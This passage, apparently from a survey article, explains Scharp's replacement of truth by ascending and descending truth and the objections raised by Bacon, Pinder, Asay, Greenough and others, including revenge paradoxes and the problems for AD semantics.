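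We can write this list without knowing which sentences about descending truth hold, so the procedure is not circular. We mainly need to check T-Out, which requires that everything on the list holds. An instance of T-Out, "if 'p' is descending true, then p", could fail only if "p" were on the list and did not hold. If "p" is itself an instance of T-Out, we have to check a still shorter sentence in the same way. This can't go on forever, so we eventually reach a sentence of another kind, such as a truth of logic.

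In this model, *m* is on the list because it is an instance of T-Out. *d* is not on the list, because it is not a truth of logic, a theorem of arithmetic or an instance of an axiom. So *d* holds, and there is no contradiction. A list does not have to include everything that follows from its members.

The two models disagree about whether the sentence "*m* is descending true" is itself descending true. The sentence is an instance of D7, which covers only the other nineteen axioms, so it is not on Bacon's list. In Bacon's model, *m* is descending true but "*m* is descending true" is not. In Scharp's model both are, because he extends his exception for T-Out to sentences stating that its instances are descending true. ADT does not settle the question.

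Scharp happily admitted that Bacon's proof is "far more elegant" than his own, which he agreed was rather baroque. Besides proving consistency, he wanted his model to bring out the similarity of his two concepts to necessity and possibility, and to show how the status of sentences about ascending and descending truth might depend on that of other sentences.

### Is ADT too weak?

Bacon complained that ADT is weak and that Scharp offers no picture of the two concepts to guide people who want to strengthen it. Bacon showed that, besides the rule about "and", one could consistently add a rule that "p" is descending true exactly when "not not p" is.

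Scharp answered that people should add whatever makes the concepts work best in AD semantics, his theory of meaning that gives sentences ascending and descending truth conditions instead of truth conditions. This is a sensible test, since the two concepts are mainly meant for use in AD semantics. But people can use it only to judge an extension they already have, and Bacon was asking for help finding one.

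Schatz (2018) raises a related objection in *On the Status of Reflection and Conservativity in Replacement Theories of Truth*. Schatz gave another consistency proof for ADT and proved that the theory is *conservative* over standard set theory, meaning that adding ADT to set theory produces no new theorems in the language of set theory. The result is reassuring because ADT does not interfere with mathematics, but it also limits what people can do with the theory.

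Mathematicians who accept a theory naturally think that everything it proves is true, and they may infer that the theory is consistent. Logicians call a principle of the form "whatever the theory proves is true" a *reflection principle*. As Schatz points out, the principle "if a sentence is proven, then it is descending true" is inconsistent with ADT, since ADT proves *d*. The corresponding principle for ascending truth is consistent but too weak, because we can't infer p from "'p' is ascending true".

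ADT's defenders could reply, following Field, that no theory has to prove its own reflection principle. Schatz answers that this doesn't excuse ADT's failure to prove such principles for ordinary arithmetic or set theory. If set theory is consistent, it can't prove that it is, and by the conservativity result, adding ADT doesn't change this. Schatz concludes that Scharp has to amend his theory if he wants it to reproduce every substantive use of truth. The objection seems right, though it concerns mathematics, and Scharp designed the two concepts mainly for semantics.

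### Axioms and rules

Bacon also objected that Scharp's solution depends too much on the difference between axioms and what follows from them. Suppose we replace the axiom *m* in ADT with *d*. The two sentences are equivalent, so the new theory has the same theorems. But it proves that one of its own axioms is not descending true. Whether the axioms are all descending true therefore depends on how we write them down.

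We could also turn all the axioms into rules of inference. For example, a rule for inferring p from "'p' is descending true" would replace T-Out. The theory would then have no axioms that could fail to be descending true, and Bacon asked why this wouldn't avoid self-refutation just as well.

Scharp welcomed this objection. He thinks it reveals a real conflict between Montague's theorem and the way logicians think about proofs. Logicians usually don't care whether a principle appears as an axiom or as a rule, but the distinction matters for the theorem. Scharp pointed out that we face the same choice even if we restate the theorem in terms of rules with premises and rules without them. Either we start from principles with the best status and accept that inference can lose it, or we insist that inference preserves that status and accept that some of our starting principles lack it.

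This deals with the suggestion about rules better than with the example of *d* and *m*. Scharp could reply to that example that ADT has at least one set of axioms that are all descending true, and that this holds even if we choose to write the theory with different axioms. Theories that keep closure can't have such a set if *d* is one of their theorems. If all their axioms were descending true, including those of logic, all their theorems would be too, including *d*, which is not descending true.

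### KF as an alternative

One theory that keeps closure is KF, named after Kripke and the logician Solomon Feferman. Its axioms state the main features of Kripke's construction in classical logic. Bacon suggested that Scharp use KF to define his two concepts. One natural way is to call a sentence descending true if it is true in KF's sense, and ascending true if its negation is not true in that sense. With the common extra axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, descending truth obeys T-Out and ascending truth obeys T-In.

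| Principle | ADT | KF |
|---|---|---|
| T-Out | Yes | Yes |
| Every instance of T-Out is descending true | Yes | No |
| Every truth of logic is descending true | Yes | No |
| Descending truth is closed under modus ponens | No | Yes |

KF would settle much that ADT leaves open. An "or" sentence would be descending true exactly when at least one of its parts is, and if a sentence is descending true, the claim that it is descending true would be too. But "*d* or not *d*" would not be descending true, because neither of its parts is.

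Scharp rejected the suggestion, mainly because KF is self-refuting. He wants an approach with "nothing ad hoc". He thinks philosophers accept self-refuting theories of truth only because the liar paradox has made them desperate, and that they would hardly accept such theories about anything else.

He also objected that KF treats ungrounded sentences as paradoxical, although many of them are harmless. Other versions of Kripke's construction give values to more sentences, but Scharp proved that no version leaves only the paradoxical ones without a value. Let *u* be "*u* is true" and let *v* be "*v* is false". The liar *v* never gets a value, but a theorist can consistently make *u* true or false. If *u* is true, "*u* or *v*" is true, but "not-*u* or *v*" has no value, because one part is false and the other has no value. If *u* is false, "not-*u* or *v*" is true and "*u* or *v*" has no value.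 If *u* has no value, neither "or" sentence has one. So at least one of the two always lacks a value, though neither is paradoxical, since each gets a value in some version.

The proof is correct, but it is a weaker reason to reject KF than the charge of self-refutation. Someone who uses KF to define the successors can admit that some unsafe sentences are not paradoxical. She would only have to accept more unsafe sentences than Scharp would like, including some truths of logic. Scharp allowed that Bacon might be right and that a self-refuting theory might be the best choice, since the new concepts only have to serve a specific purpose in semantics, but he doesn't expect this.

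## Do revenge paradoxes return for the new concepts?

Scharp counts KF's self-refutation as one form of revenge. In *Truth, Revenge, and Internalizability* (2014), he claims that his own approach does not give rise to revenge paradoxes of any kind.

The consistency proof for ADT supports part of this claim. If set theory is consistent, nobody can derive a contradiction from ADT's axioms, however they combine "ascending true", "descending true" and "safe". A critic therefore has to add another concept or principle, or find a fault in ADT other than inconsistency.

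### Beall's three recipes

The logician Jc Beall explained how critics usually construct such objections. As Beall (2007), in *Prolegomenon to future revenge*, describes it, a theorist with a solution to the liar builds an artificial *model language* and proves that "true" behaves consistently in it. She then claims that English works in the same way. She usually carries out the proof in a second language, the *metalanguage*. Her critic looks for a notion that the model language lacks. In Scharp's summary, Beall has three recipes, which differ in where the critic finds this notion:

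1. The theorist uses it in the metalanguage to classify sentences of the model language. "Neither true nor false" is an example.
2. The metalanguage can express it, even if the theorist never uses it.
3. English can express it, even if the metalanguage cannot.

The critic then argues that the model language would become inconsistent if it could express the notion. She concludes that the language is consistent only because it can express less than English can, so it does not explain how English deals with the liar paradox.

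Beall thinks some of this revenge is "too easy". Theorists build their model languages with classical set theory, much as physicists use idealised models, and they need not claim that English works like those tools. So finding something in the metalanguage that the model language cannot express is not enough to refute a theory. Scharp thinks the best recent theories avoid the first two recipes anyway. Field's theory, for example, needs no separate metalanguage.

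Scharp uses the third recipe against Field, with a notion called *exclusion negation*, which he writes as "Xnot" in the 2010 draft. A sentence is Xnot true if it has any status other than truth. Exclusion negation obeys excluded middle (either p or Xnot p) and explosion (from p and Xnot p, anything follows). Let *x* be the sentence "*x* is Xnot true".

1. Either *x* is true or *x* is Xnot true. (*Excluded middle*.)
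2. Suppose that *x* is true.
3. Then *x* is Xnot true. (*Substitution* and *T-Out*, from 2.)
4. Suppose instead that *x* is Xnot true.
5. Then *x* is true. (*T-In* and *substitution*, from 4.)
6. Either way, *x* is true and Xnot true. (*Reasoning by cases*, from 1 to 5.)
7. Therefore 0 = 1. (*Explosion*, from 6.)

Field accepts T-In and T-Out, so he has to reject "Xnot". He grants that the word has a meaning but considers the concept incoherent. Scharp replies that the linguists Jay Atlas and Laurence Horn find exclusion negation in ordinary English. He also quotes Kripke's remark that liar sentences "are not true in the object language". If Kripke's "not" were the weaker negation of his own theory, the remark would have no truth value.

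Beall gives a similar derivation but concludes, more cautiously, that a language that allows reasoning by cases cannot have both this kind of negation and a predicate that obeys T-In and T-Out. The derivation does not show which of them to give up. Field gives up the negation. Scharp keeps it, since "not" in ADT obeys both rules for this negation, and gives up the idea that one predicate can obey both T-In and T-Out. The example therefore counts against Field only if English contains exclusion negation, and Scharp has some linguistic evidence that it does.

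### Contradiction or self-refutation

Beall's recipes for revenge paradoxes all end in a contradiction, and Scharp thinks they leave out half of the problem. He distinguishes an *inconsistency problem* for non-classical theories from a *self-refutation problem* for classical ones. Attempts to avoid one tend to lead to the other.

Suppose a theorist holds that liar sentences are neither true nor false. Her theory implies that the sentence R from earlier, "R is false or neither true nor false", is true if and only if it is false or neither. To avoid a contradiction, she weakens her logic and classifies the whole "if and only if" statement as neither true nor false. But her theory implies that statement, so the theory now implies that part of itself is not true. She can avoid this by saying that "neither true nor false" is itself undefined for some sentences, including R. But then her theory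 becomes inconsistent when she applies it to a language with a version of the phrase that is defined for every sentence.

Scharp traces both problems to the equivalence between L and its own instance of T-Out. If a theorist weakens her logic to break the equivalence, her theory becomes inconsistent for languages with stronger resources, such as "Xnot". If she keeps classical logic and treats the instance like L, her theory is self-refuting. ADT avoids both outcomes because it allows equivalent sentences to differ in status, as *d* and *m* do.

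In his replies, Scharp gives three reasons why self-refutation is bad:

- A theory of truth should help linguists state the truth conditions of sentences, including the sentences of the theory itself. A self-refuting theory gets these wrong, because it classifies its own principles as untrue in the very circumstances in which they are correct.
- To believe something is to take it to be true, and to assert it is to present it as true. So nobody could rationally and sincerely assert a theory that implies its own untruth.
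- Some self-refuting theories are presumably better than others, but their defenders cannot call the best one true. They need another word, such as "right", and the sentence "this sentence is not right" then brings the paradox back.

### Stating the theory in its own language

Theorists often respond to revenge by restricting their theories to languages that lack the troublesome notion. Scharp tries to rule this out by requiring that a theory be internalisable, meaning that it can be stated in the language it covers. Tarski's hierarchy fails this requirement because a theory of truth for one of its languages is always stated in a higher one.

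Scharp wants a theory of truth to help explain natural languages, and people can always add the theory's own vocabulary to the language they speak. The theory must therefore also cover the enlarged language, or its defenders would be speaking a language they could not explain. Scharp argues that this requirement makes properly formulated revenge objections decisive.

ADT seems to avoid revenge paradoxes. Once we add "ascending true", "descending true" and "safe" to English, we can state ADT's axioms in English, because they otherwise use only logic, arithmetic and names for sentences. The axioms apply to every sentence of this enlarged language, including themselves, and D7 makes the other axioms descending true, so we don't need a metalanguage.

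The consistency proof for ADT covers only a formal language whose semantic words are the three new ones. English with these words added still contains "true" and everything people can define with it. So whether Scharp's approach avoids revenge paradoxes depends on his account of the ordinary word "true" as well as on ADT.

### Trying to build a new liar

The most obvious way to attack ADT is to follow Beall's first recipe and use the statuses that ADT itself assigns. Here are five candidates:

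| What the sentence says about itself | Is it the case? | Status in ADT |
|---|---|---|
| It does not have the best status. | Yes | Unsafe |
| It has the worst status. | No | Unsafe |
| It is unsafe or has the worst status. | Yes | Unsafe |
| It is not both safe and true. | Yes | Unsafe |
| It is unsafe. | ADT leaves this open | Unsafe or worst |

The first two are *d* and *a*, since the best status is being descending true and the worst is not being ascending true. The next is *r*, the sentence "*r* is unsafe or not ascending true". It corresponds to R, which caused so much trouble for the theory of truth-value gaps.

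1. Suppose that *r* is descending true.
2. Then *r* is unsafe or not ascending true. (*Substitution* and *D1*, from 1.)
3. But descending true sentences are safe and ascending true, so *r* is not descending true.
4. Every sentence that is not descending true is unsafe or not ascending true, so *r* is too.
5. So *r* is ascending true. (*A1* and *substitution*, from 4.)
6. So *r* is unsafe. (*M2*, from 3 and 5.)

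In the theory of gaps, we would use T-In at line 5 to conclude that R is true, which contradicts the claim that R is neither true nor false. A1 implies only that *r* is ascending true, as we should expect of an unsafe sentence.

"Safe and true" needs interpretation because ADT does not contain the word "true". If we replace "true" with "descending true", the word "safe" adds nothing, since all descending true sentences are safe. If we replace "true" with "ascending true", the result is the same, because every safe sentence that is ascending true is also descending true. Either way, "safe and true" applies to exactly the descending true sentences, so the new liar behaves like *d*.

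"This sentence is unsafe" is more like a truth-teller. It cannot be descending true, because by D1 it would then be unsafe, and unsafe sentences are not descending true. If it is ascending true, it is unsafe, as it says. If it is not ascending true, it is safe, and what it says is not the case. Both options are consistent, but Scharp wants as few unsafe sentences as possible, which favours treating it as safe.

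### The missing status

One further candidate does bring the paradox back. ADT proves *d* and refutes its negation, yet both sentences are unsafe. In his review, Ripley says the difference between them seems clear: according to ADT, *d* is true and its negation is not. But ADT "has been designed not to be able to express this".

Suppose we add a predicate "holds" to mark the difference, so that a sentence holds if and only if what it says is the case. This predicate obeys both T-In and T-Out, so "this sentence does not hold" leads to a contradiction in the same way as L does.

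ADT can mark the difference in another way, since it contains enough arithmetic to express "is a theorem of ADT", and *d* is a theorem. But it cannot prove that the negation of *d* is *not* a theorem. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, such a proof would show that ADT is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out ADT proving its own consistency.

Scharp can reply that "holds" is just the old concept of truth under another name, so its inconsistency is no surprise. This is a good reply to the charge that ADT is inconsistent, but his argument about the word "right" now applies to his own theory. People who accept ADT cannot say that all its theorems are descending true, because *d* is not. Saying only that the theorems are ascending true does not distinguish *d* from its negation, which they reject. They too seem to need a word like "right". Ripley does not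 think a cleverer theory would have avoided this, since any consistent replacement for truth has to lose some of truth's usefulness.

### Is immunity cheap?

Bacon was not impressed that ADT avoids revenge, because he thought revenge arises only for people who try to say which sentences are paradoxical. Calling truth inconsistent doesn't identify which instances of the T-schema to reject, and the definition of "safe" doesn't identify which sentences are safe. Revenge might return if Scharp said more about safety.

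Bacon illustrated the problem with a sentence L\*. According to L\*, either L\* is untrue, or snow is white even though "snow is white" is untrue. The instances of the T-schema for L\* and for "snow is white" are jointly inconsistent. Most theorists would blame the instance for L\*, but Bacon thought that Scharp's theory doesn't determine which one is at fault. Scharp answered that it does, because he had stipulated that grounded sentences are safe. The instance for "snow is white" is grounded, so the instance for L\* is at fault.

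Scharp also rejected Bacon's account of where revenge comes from. Non-classical theorists usually accept every instance of the T-schema, so they do not need to say which ones fail, but they still face revenge. Some paradoxes about truth do not use the T-schema, and attempts to solve them lead to revenge too. Scharp thinks that revenge arises because principles of a theory are equivalent to liar sentences. ADT lets equivalent sentences differ in status, so he concluded that no further detail about safety could bring revenge back.

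The first part of this answer is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. New principles about which sentences are safe can contradict the axioms even if equivalent sentences may differ in status. For example, the principle that all theorems of ADT are safe would contradict ADT, because *d* is a theorem.

Bacon (2014), in *Can The Classical Logician Avoid The Revenge Paradoxes?*, considered classical theories that restrict the T-schema to sentences that meet some condition, such as being unparadoxical. According to Scharp's summary, he proved that every such theory has theorems that do not meet the condition. Take the sentence *k*, "*k* is not both unparadoxical and true". If *k* were unparadoxical, the restricted T-schema would apply to it, and *k* would be true if and only if it was not true. So *k* is paradoxical. It is therefore not both unparadoxical and true, which is what *k*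 says. The theory thus proves both *k* and that *k* is paradoxical.

The same argument works in ADT if we replace "unparadoxical" with "safe" and "true" with "descending true". ADT therefore proves some sentences that it classifies with the liars, as Bacon found other classical theories do.

### How bad is an unsafe theorem?

Scharp does not think that this makes ADT self-refuting. If the only statuses are "true" and "not true", a theory that denies the truth of its own theorems gives them the worst status there is. ADT has three statuses, so its theorems can lack the best one without having the worst. He considers such a theory acceptable on two conditions:

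- People can rationally believe and assert some unsafe sentences.
- Reasoning from the theory's descending true axioms never leads to a sentence that is not ascending true.

ADT meets the second condition if it is consistent. Whenever it proves p, it also proves, by A1, that "p" is ascending true, so only an inconsistent ADT could prove that one of its theorems has the worst status. The first condition is harder to assess. Someone who accepts ADT can rationally assert *d*, because she can prove it, but she can't rationally assert its negation. So the proof, rather than the status of *d*, entitles her to assert it.

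A defender of truth-value gaps could try the same defence by saying that some of her theorems are neither true nor false, that this is better than being false, and that people can rationally assert them. In his review of the book, Read compares Scharp with the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who accepts T-Out but holds that some of its instances are not true. Scharp calls Maudlin's theory self-refuting. Read thinks Scharp overlooks how similar his own view is, since he also believes that some instances of T-Out for ordinary truth are not true.

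Read's example is "This sentence is false or paradoxical". Scharp counts it as paradoxical, but he cannot infer that it is *true* that the sentence is paradoxical, because then the sentence itself would seem to be true. Read says the only way to avoid bafflement here is to reject truth as inconsistent and replace it with ascending and descending truth.

The two theories still differ, because Maudlin has to deny the truth of some instances of his central principle, whereas every instance of D1 is descending true. ADT refutes itself less than its rivals do, because only consequences of its axioms can fail to be descending true. But if a theory includes its theorems as well as its axioms, Scharp has reduced the self-refutation problem, not eliminated it.

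### Pinder's paradox

Mark Pinder looked for revenge in Scharp's account of the ordinary word "true" rather than in ADT. On Scharp's account, people can interpret the word by either of two *alethic standards*, one that applies it to the ascending true sentences and one that applies it to the descending true ones. In AD semantics, a sentence's parts then determine its ascending and descending truth conditions.

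In *A Revenge Problem Without the Concept of Truth*, Pinder (2015) introduced the predicate "true-from-some-context", which does not depend on which of the two standards is used. "*x* is true-from-some-context" is ascending true if and only if "*x* is true" is ascending true under at least one of the standards. The same holds with "descending true" in place of "ascending true" throughout.

Let *f* be the sentence "*f* is not true-from-some-context". Pinder's argument also uses the rule from AD semantics that "not p" is ascending true if and only if "p" is not ascending true. Since *f* has the same status under both standards, we can leave the standards out.

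1. Suppose that *f* is ascending true.
2. Then "*f* is true-from-some-context" is not ascending true. (*Rule for "not"*, from 1.)
3. So "*f* is ascending true" is not ascending true. (*Definition*, from 2.)
4. So *f* is not ascending true. (*A1*, from 3.)
5. This contradicts the supposition, so *f* is not ascending true, and therefore not descending true either.
6. So "*f* is true-from-some-context" is descending true, because its negation is *f*, which is not ascending true. (*M1*, from 5.)
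7. So either "*f* is ascending true" or "*f* is descending true" is descending true. (*Definition*, from 6.)
8. So *f* is ascending true or descending true. (*D1*, from 7.)

Line 8 contradicts line 5.

Pinder considered several replies Scharp might give. One is that English has no such predicate, but people could easily introduce it, or they could point at Pinder's definition and say, "What I'm saying now doesn't fall under this." Scharp himself had argued against other theorists that a harmless-looking language can import a revenge paradox by referring indirectly to another language.

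Scharp could also object that if "true" depends on who is assessing it, any predicate built from "true" must depend on the assessor too, just as "I from Alice's perspective" does not refer to Alice. Pinder answered that the hyphenated predicate is a single new term with its own definition. We could likewise define "I-from-Alice's-perspective" as an awkward name for Alice.

Scharp's most natural response is that truth-from-some-context is itself an inconsistent concept. But the derivation also uses his own concepts, and his consistency proof covers only ADT, not the combination of ADT with AD semantics. Pinder also argued that some concepts come in clusters. For example, it would make no sense to call the concept of east inconsistent but keep north, south and west. Similarly, anyone who understands that a sentence can be true relative to a standard can also understand that there is *some*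 standard by which it is true. Pinder thinks that if we have to abandon one of these ideas, we have to abandon the other too.

The argument about clusters is less persuasive than the point about the consistency proof. People can understand "true in Tarski's first language" and "true in his second language" without being able to generalise consistently over all the levels. But Scharp had claimed that his approach produces no revenge paradoxes at all, and this contradiction uses only his own principles and a new definition.

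### The trouble with "not"

Pinder later found that the problem was both worse and easier to repair than he had thought. In *Not Wanted*, Pinder showed that AD semantics produces a contradiction even for the ordinary liar sentence. Scharp had reasoned informally that if we interpret "true" as "descending true", L is unsafe for the same reason as *d*. He had not worked through the rules of his own semantics, which give a different result:

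1. "L is descending true" is not descending true. (ADT proves this, as it does for *d*.)
2. So "L is not descending true" is descending true, which means that L is. (*Rule for "not"*, from 1.)
3. So "L is descending true" is ascending true. (*A1*, from 2.)
4. So "L is not descending true" is not ascending true, which means that L is not. (*Rule for "not"*, from 3.)

Lines 2 and 4 imply that L is descending true but not ascending true, which is impossible.

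Pinder blamed the rule for "not", which AD semantics applies to both concepts separately. This rule conflicts with ADT. According to the rule, "p" is ascending true if and only if "not p" is not ascending true. According to M1, "not p" is not ascending true if and only if "p" is *descending* true. Together they imply that the two concepts always agree, so every sentence would be safe. But ADT proves that *d* is unsafe.

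He therefore proposed a new version, AD\* semantics, with rules that swap the two concepts:

- "Not p" is ascending true if and only if "p" is not descending true.
- "Not p" is descending true if and only if "p" is not ascending true.

L is now unsafe, as Scharp intended. Scharp would have to add to ADT the principle that a sentence is ascending true if and only if its negation is not descending true. But Bacon's model shows that he can do so consistently.

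The same repair blocks the paradox about *f*. If *f* is ascending true, the new rules imply only that "*f* is true-from-some-context" is not *descending* true, so line 2 of the earlier argument no longer follows. Pinder proved that *f* is unsafe under both standards. He thus answered his own objection on Scharp's behalf. He wrote that nobody had yet raised a revenge paradox against AD\* semantics, but he did not see how anyone could rule one out for good, because people can always add new concepts to a natural language.

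### The trouble with "if" and "and"

Pinder also noticed that the rules for the other connectives require more than ADT provides. He left open whether Scharp could strengthen ADT enough to support them, but at least two of these rules conflict with ADT's existing axioms.

Under the rule for "if", "if p, then q" is descending true exactly when, if "p" is descending true, "q" is too. So if "p" and "if p, then q" are both descending true, "q" must be too. This is closure under modus ponens, which Scharp had to leave out of ADT because of Montague's theorem. Pinder mentioned in a footnote that the rule leads to a contradiction, but did not press the point because Scharp had not discussed conditionals in this connection.

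The rule for "and" makes "p and q" ascending true exactly when both parts are. ADT rules this out because of the contradiction "*d* and not *d*". Pinder missed this conflict because his summary of ADT lists the faulty half of the rule as an axiom.

Swapping the concepts, as Pinder did for "not", would not help here. ADT proves *d*, so it also proves "*d* and *d*", which is therefore ascending true. The parts of "*d* and not *d*" are unsafe too, but that sentence is not ascending true. So no rule based only on the statuses of the parts can give the right status to every "and" sentence.

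Scharp's xeno models avoid this difficulty because a sentence's status in them also depends on its form and on the worlds where it holds. He could try to build the same kind of information into AD semantics. Until he does, the consistency proof applies to ADT but not to the theory of meaning he designed it for.

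## Can the new concepts do the work that truth did?

Scharp wants ascending and descending truth to serve two purposes that truth now serves. People use "true" to endorse, reject and generalise about claims without repeating them, and linguists and philosophers use it to explain what sentences mean. The new concepts' consistency would be of little use if they could serve neither purpose.

### Endorsing, rejecting and generalising

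A speaker can endorse a claim indirectly by calling it descending true, since endorsement requires T-Out, and reject it by saying that it is not ascending true, since rejection requires T-In. She cannot swap the two concepts. Calling the claim ascending true would not commit her to it, because a sentence and its negation can both be ascending true. Saying that it is not descending true would not reject it, because ADT proves the descending liar *d* ("*d* is not descending true") even though *d* is not descending true.

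In generalisations, the choice between the successors depends on where "true" appears. For example, "a rational person should believe something only if it is true" sums up countless claims like "a rational person should believe that grass is green only if grass is green". Scharp replaces "true" with "descending true" here, because T-Out lets us infer that grass is green from "'grass is green' is descending true". In "a rational person should believe something if it is true", he uses "ascending true", because we have to make the opposite inference, from the claim that grass is green to "'grass is green' is ascending true", which requires T-In.

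Each new generalisation implies all the claims it sums up, but it also implies too much about unsafe sentences. The first implies that a rational person should not believe *d*, although she can prove it. The second implies that she should believe both *d* and its negation, since both are ascending true. Swapping ascending and descending truth would remove these consequences, but the generalisations would then no longer imply all the claims they are meant to sum up.

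Asay traces all these uses of "true" to a single feature, *same-saying*. If Sophia says that the store is sold out of yeast, Phil can answer, "If that's true, we can't bake bread today." His answer amounts to "If the store is sold out of yeast, we can't bake bread today," which neither endorses nor rejects her claim. Neither successor works like this for every sentence. Unless a sentence is safe, calling it descending true says more than the sentence does, and calling it ascending true says less.

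### Greenough's problem

Greenough points out that people who accept Scharp's theory cannot always endorse it using the new concepts. Suppose Ann agrees with all of *Replacing Truth* and says, "Every claim in Scharp's book is descending true." One of these claims is that *d* is not descending true. This claim is *d* itself, so Ann has implied that *d* is descending true, which contradicts the claim she wanted to endorse. If she calls the claim ascending true instead, she has not endorsed it.

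Rejection has a matching problem. ADT refutes the ascending liar *a* ("*a* is not ascending true"), so people who accept ADT should reject *a*. But if they try to reject it by saying that it is not ascending true, they assert *a*.

Ann can partly get around this by saying that every instance of D1 is descending true. That commits her to those instances, and *d* follows from one of them by ordinary logic. But this works only because she knows which claim she wants to endorse and how to derive it. It would not help her endorse "whatever Bob said this morning" if Bob had said *d*.

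Scharp gave two answers in 2018. The first was that the new concepts may not need to be devices of endorsement and rejection at all, because he designed them mainly for semantics. The second was that no consistent concept could do the job perfectly. He proposed two conditions for a perfect device of endorsement, a predicate "E":

- **Commitment:** If "p" is E, then p.
- **Availability:** If p is provable, then it is also provable that "p" is E.

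He uses the second condition to express the idea that anyone who may assert a claim may also endorse it indirectly, with provability standing in for what people may assert. By Montague's theorem, the two conditions are inconsistent. To see why, let *e* be the sentence "*e* is not E".

1. Suppose that *e* is E.
2. Then *e* is not E. (*Commitment* and *substitution*, from 1.)
3. This contradicts the supposition, so *e* is not E.
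4. Line 3 is *e*, so we have proved *e*. It is therefore provable that *e* is E. (*Availability*, from 3.)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. A similar argument rules out a perfect device of rejection. Scharp concluded that the idea of such a device is defective, and he dropped availability. He kept weaker notions, which he called *endorsement\** and *rejection\**, using Greenough's names. People can endorse\* a claim by calling it descending true, and reject\* it by denying that it is ascending true. They then have to accept that they can properly assert some claims, such as *d*, that they cannot properly endorse indirectly.

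The proof shows that Greenough's problem would affect any consistent successor. But commitment alone is a very low standard. A predicate that applied to no sentence would meet it, because "if 'p' is E, then p" would hold automatically. Yet nobody could use this predicate to endorse anything correctly. Descending truth is useful for endorsement only if people can often tell that it applies. By M3, they can call "p" descending true if they know that p and that "p" is safe. So they also need to know which sentences are safe.

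### From one condition to two

Scharp does not think the paradoxes threaten the expressive role of truth enough to justify replacing the concept. He likes a joke he attributes to Stephen Yablo, in which someone grants that truth works in practice but asks whether it works in theory. The theory he worries about is truth-conditional semantics.

According to this kind of semantics, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This sounds trivial because the sentence is in the same language as the theory. The theory is more informative when applied to the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß", which is also true if and only if snow is white. Since the two sentences are true under the same condition, the theory assigns them the same meaning. A good theory derives such a condition for every sentence from the meanings of its words and how they fit together. But for the liar sentence L, it implies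 that L is true if and only if L is not true.

In AD semantics, each sentence has two conditions instead of one:

| Sentence | Ascending true | Descending true |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | If and only if snow is white | If and only if snow is white |
| "This sentence is not descending true" | Always | Never |
| "It is raining, and this sentence is not descending true" | If and only if it is raining | Never |

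These conditions follow from ADT and Scharp's rule that grounded sentences are safe. The last sentence is a contingent liar. On a dry day it is false because its first half is false, so it is grounded and not ascending true. When it rains, it behaves like *d*.

In the 2010 draft, Scharp outlined three stages by which a linguist could derive such conditions. The linguist first represents what someone said by its logical form and context. She then uses a mathematical model to assign it the value 1 or 0 in each possible situation. Finally, she translates these values into a conclusion about the original utterance.

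Scharp argued that only the last stage needs new concepts. The middle stage uses *truth in a model*, a relation between a sentence and a mathematical structure. This relation obeys neither T-In nor T-Out, because a model can give words strange meanings and need not match the real world. But the usual last stage determines whether an utterance is *true* in its context, which leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true in any context". Scharp's last stage instead determines whether the utterance is ascending true and whether it is descending true.

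He illustrated this with a conversation between Clancy, who is a cook, and Ned. Clancy says, "I am a cook." The model assigns 1 to his sentence in exactly the situations where he is a cook. So the sentence is ascending true if and only if Clancy is a cook, and descending true under the same condition.

Clancy then writes "Clancy is a cook" on a blackboard and says, "The sentence is true." The linguist reads "true" as "ascending true" when she works out the remark's ascending truth condition, and as "descending true" when she works out its descending truth condition. (This is the simpler of the draft's two versions.) The sentence on the blackboard is both ascending true and descending true, so Clancy's remark is also both in its context.

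Finally, Ned writes "the sentence is not true" on the blackboard, referring to that same sentence. Scharp reached the result he wanted, that Ned's sentence is ascending true but not descending true, but his calculation contains a slip. If "true" is read as "ascending true", Ned's sentence is *a*. Since *a* is ascending true, "the sentence is ascending true" gets the value 1, so its negation should get 0, but Scharp gave it 1. If "true" is read as "descending true", the sentence is *d*, and "the sentence is descending true" gets 0. Its negation should get 1, but Scharp gave it 0.

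With these values corrected, Ned's sentence would be descending true but not ascending true, which is impossible. This is the problem with "not" that Pinder later found, and his revised rule gives the result Scharp wanted. The example still works for Clancy's two remarks, provided "Clancy is a cook" is descending true when Clancy is a cook.

### Is "snow is white" descending true?

Asay argues that nobody can tell whether ordinary sentences like this are descending true. The difficulty is that the axioms explain ascending truth, descending truth and safety only in terms of one another:

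1. Snow is white, so "snow is white" is ascending true. (*A1*.)
2. So "snow is white" is safe if and only if it is descending true. (*M2*, from 1.)
3. Since snow is white, "snow is white" is descending true if it is safe. (*M3*.)

To know whether "snow is white" is safe, we need to know whether it is descending true, and vice versa. D5 to D7 do not break this circle, because they do not cover sentences about snow. In Bacon's minimal model, "snow is white" is not descending true.

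If Asay is right, the new concepts fail for ordinary claims as well as for liar sentences. Asay compares "descending true" with the predicate "is believed by an omniscient God who hopes to retire in Kentucky". Anyone who applies this predicate to a claim is committed to the claim, because an omniscient God believes only what is so. But nobody can use the predicate, because nobody knows which claims it applies to.

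Rejection fails in the same way. Suppose Sophia says that pizza is poisonous and Phil knows that it isn't. He wants to say that her claim is not ascending true. But the axioms allow "pizza is poisonous" and "pizza is not poisonous" both to be ascending true, so what he knows about pizza does not entitle him to say this.

Scharp needs ordinary sentences to be safe, and Asay considers two ways in which he might try to guarantee it:

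- **He could declare them safe.** Asay answers that Scharp may decide what "safe" means, but not which sentences then fit that meaning. Given that snow is white, declaring "snow is white" safe amounts to declaring it descending true, and this is not up to him.
- **He could make their safety part of what "safe" means.** Asay calls this ad hoc, because philosophers could equally well rescue truth by keeping only those of its principles that cause no paradox. Scharp would also have to cover future sentences, including some that use concepts nobody has yet.

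If Scharp does neither, he is only assuming that ordinary sentences are safe, which Asay calls a "leap of faith".

Asay also suggests that "descending true" may be undefined for most sentences, which would leave no fact for anyone to discover. Suppose, by analogy, that someone invents the word "scharpy" and says only that every sentence in Scharp's published work is scharpy. A sentence about a wedding between an echidna and a paperclip has presumably never appeared there. The definition does not settle whether that sentence is scharpy, and nothing else could, because the word has no other source of meaning.

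### Measuring truth like length

Scharp requires all sentences without semantic words to be safe, but this requirement is not an axiom of ADT. In the 2010 draft, he said that he could have built it in, but that this would have complicated the theory. Asay infers from the requirement's absence that Scharp does not regard it as part of the meaning of "safe". But the draft also contains an account of the two concepts in which the axioms are only part of their definition.

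Scharp modelled this account on the theory of measurement. A system for measuring length has three parts:

- **Physical objects**, such as rods that people can lay end to end.
- **A formal theory of ideal rods**, with rules for "longer than" and for joining rods.
- **The positive real numbers**, with "greater than" and addition.

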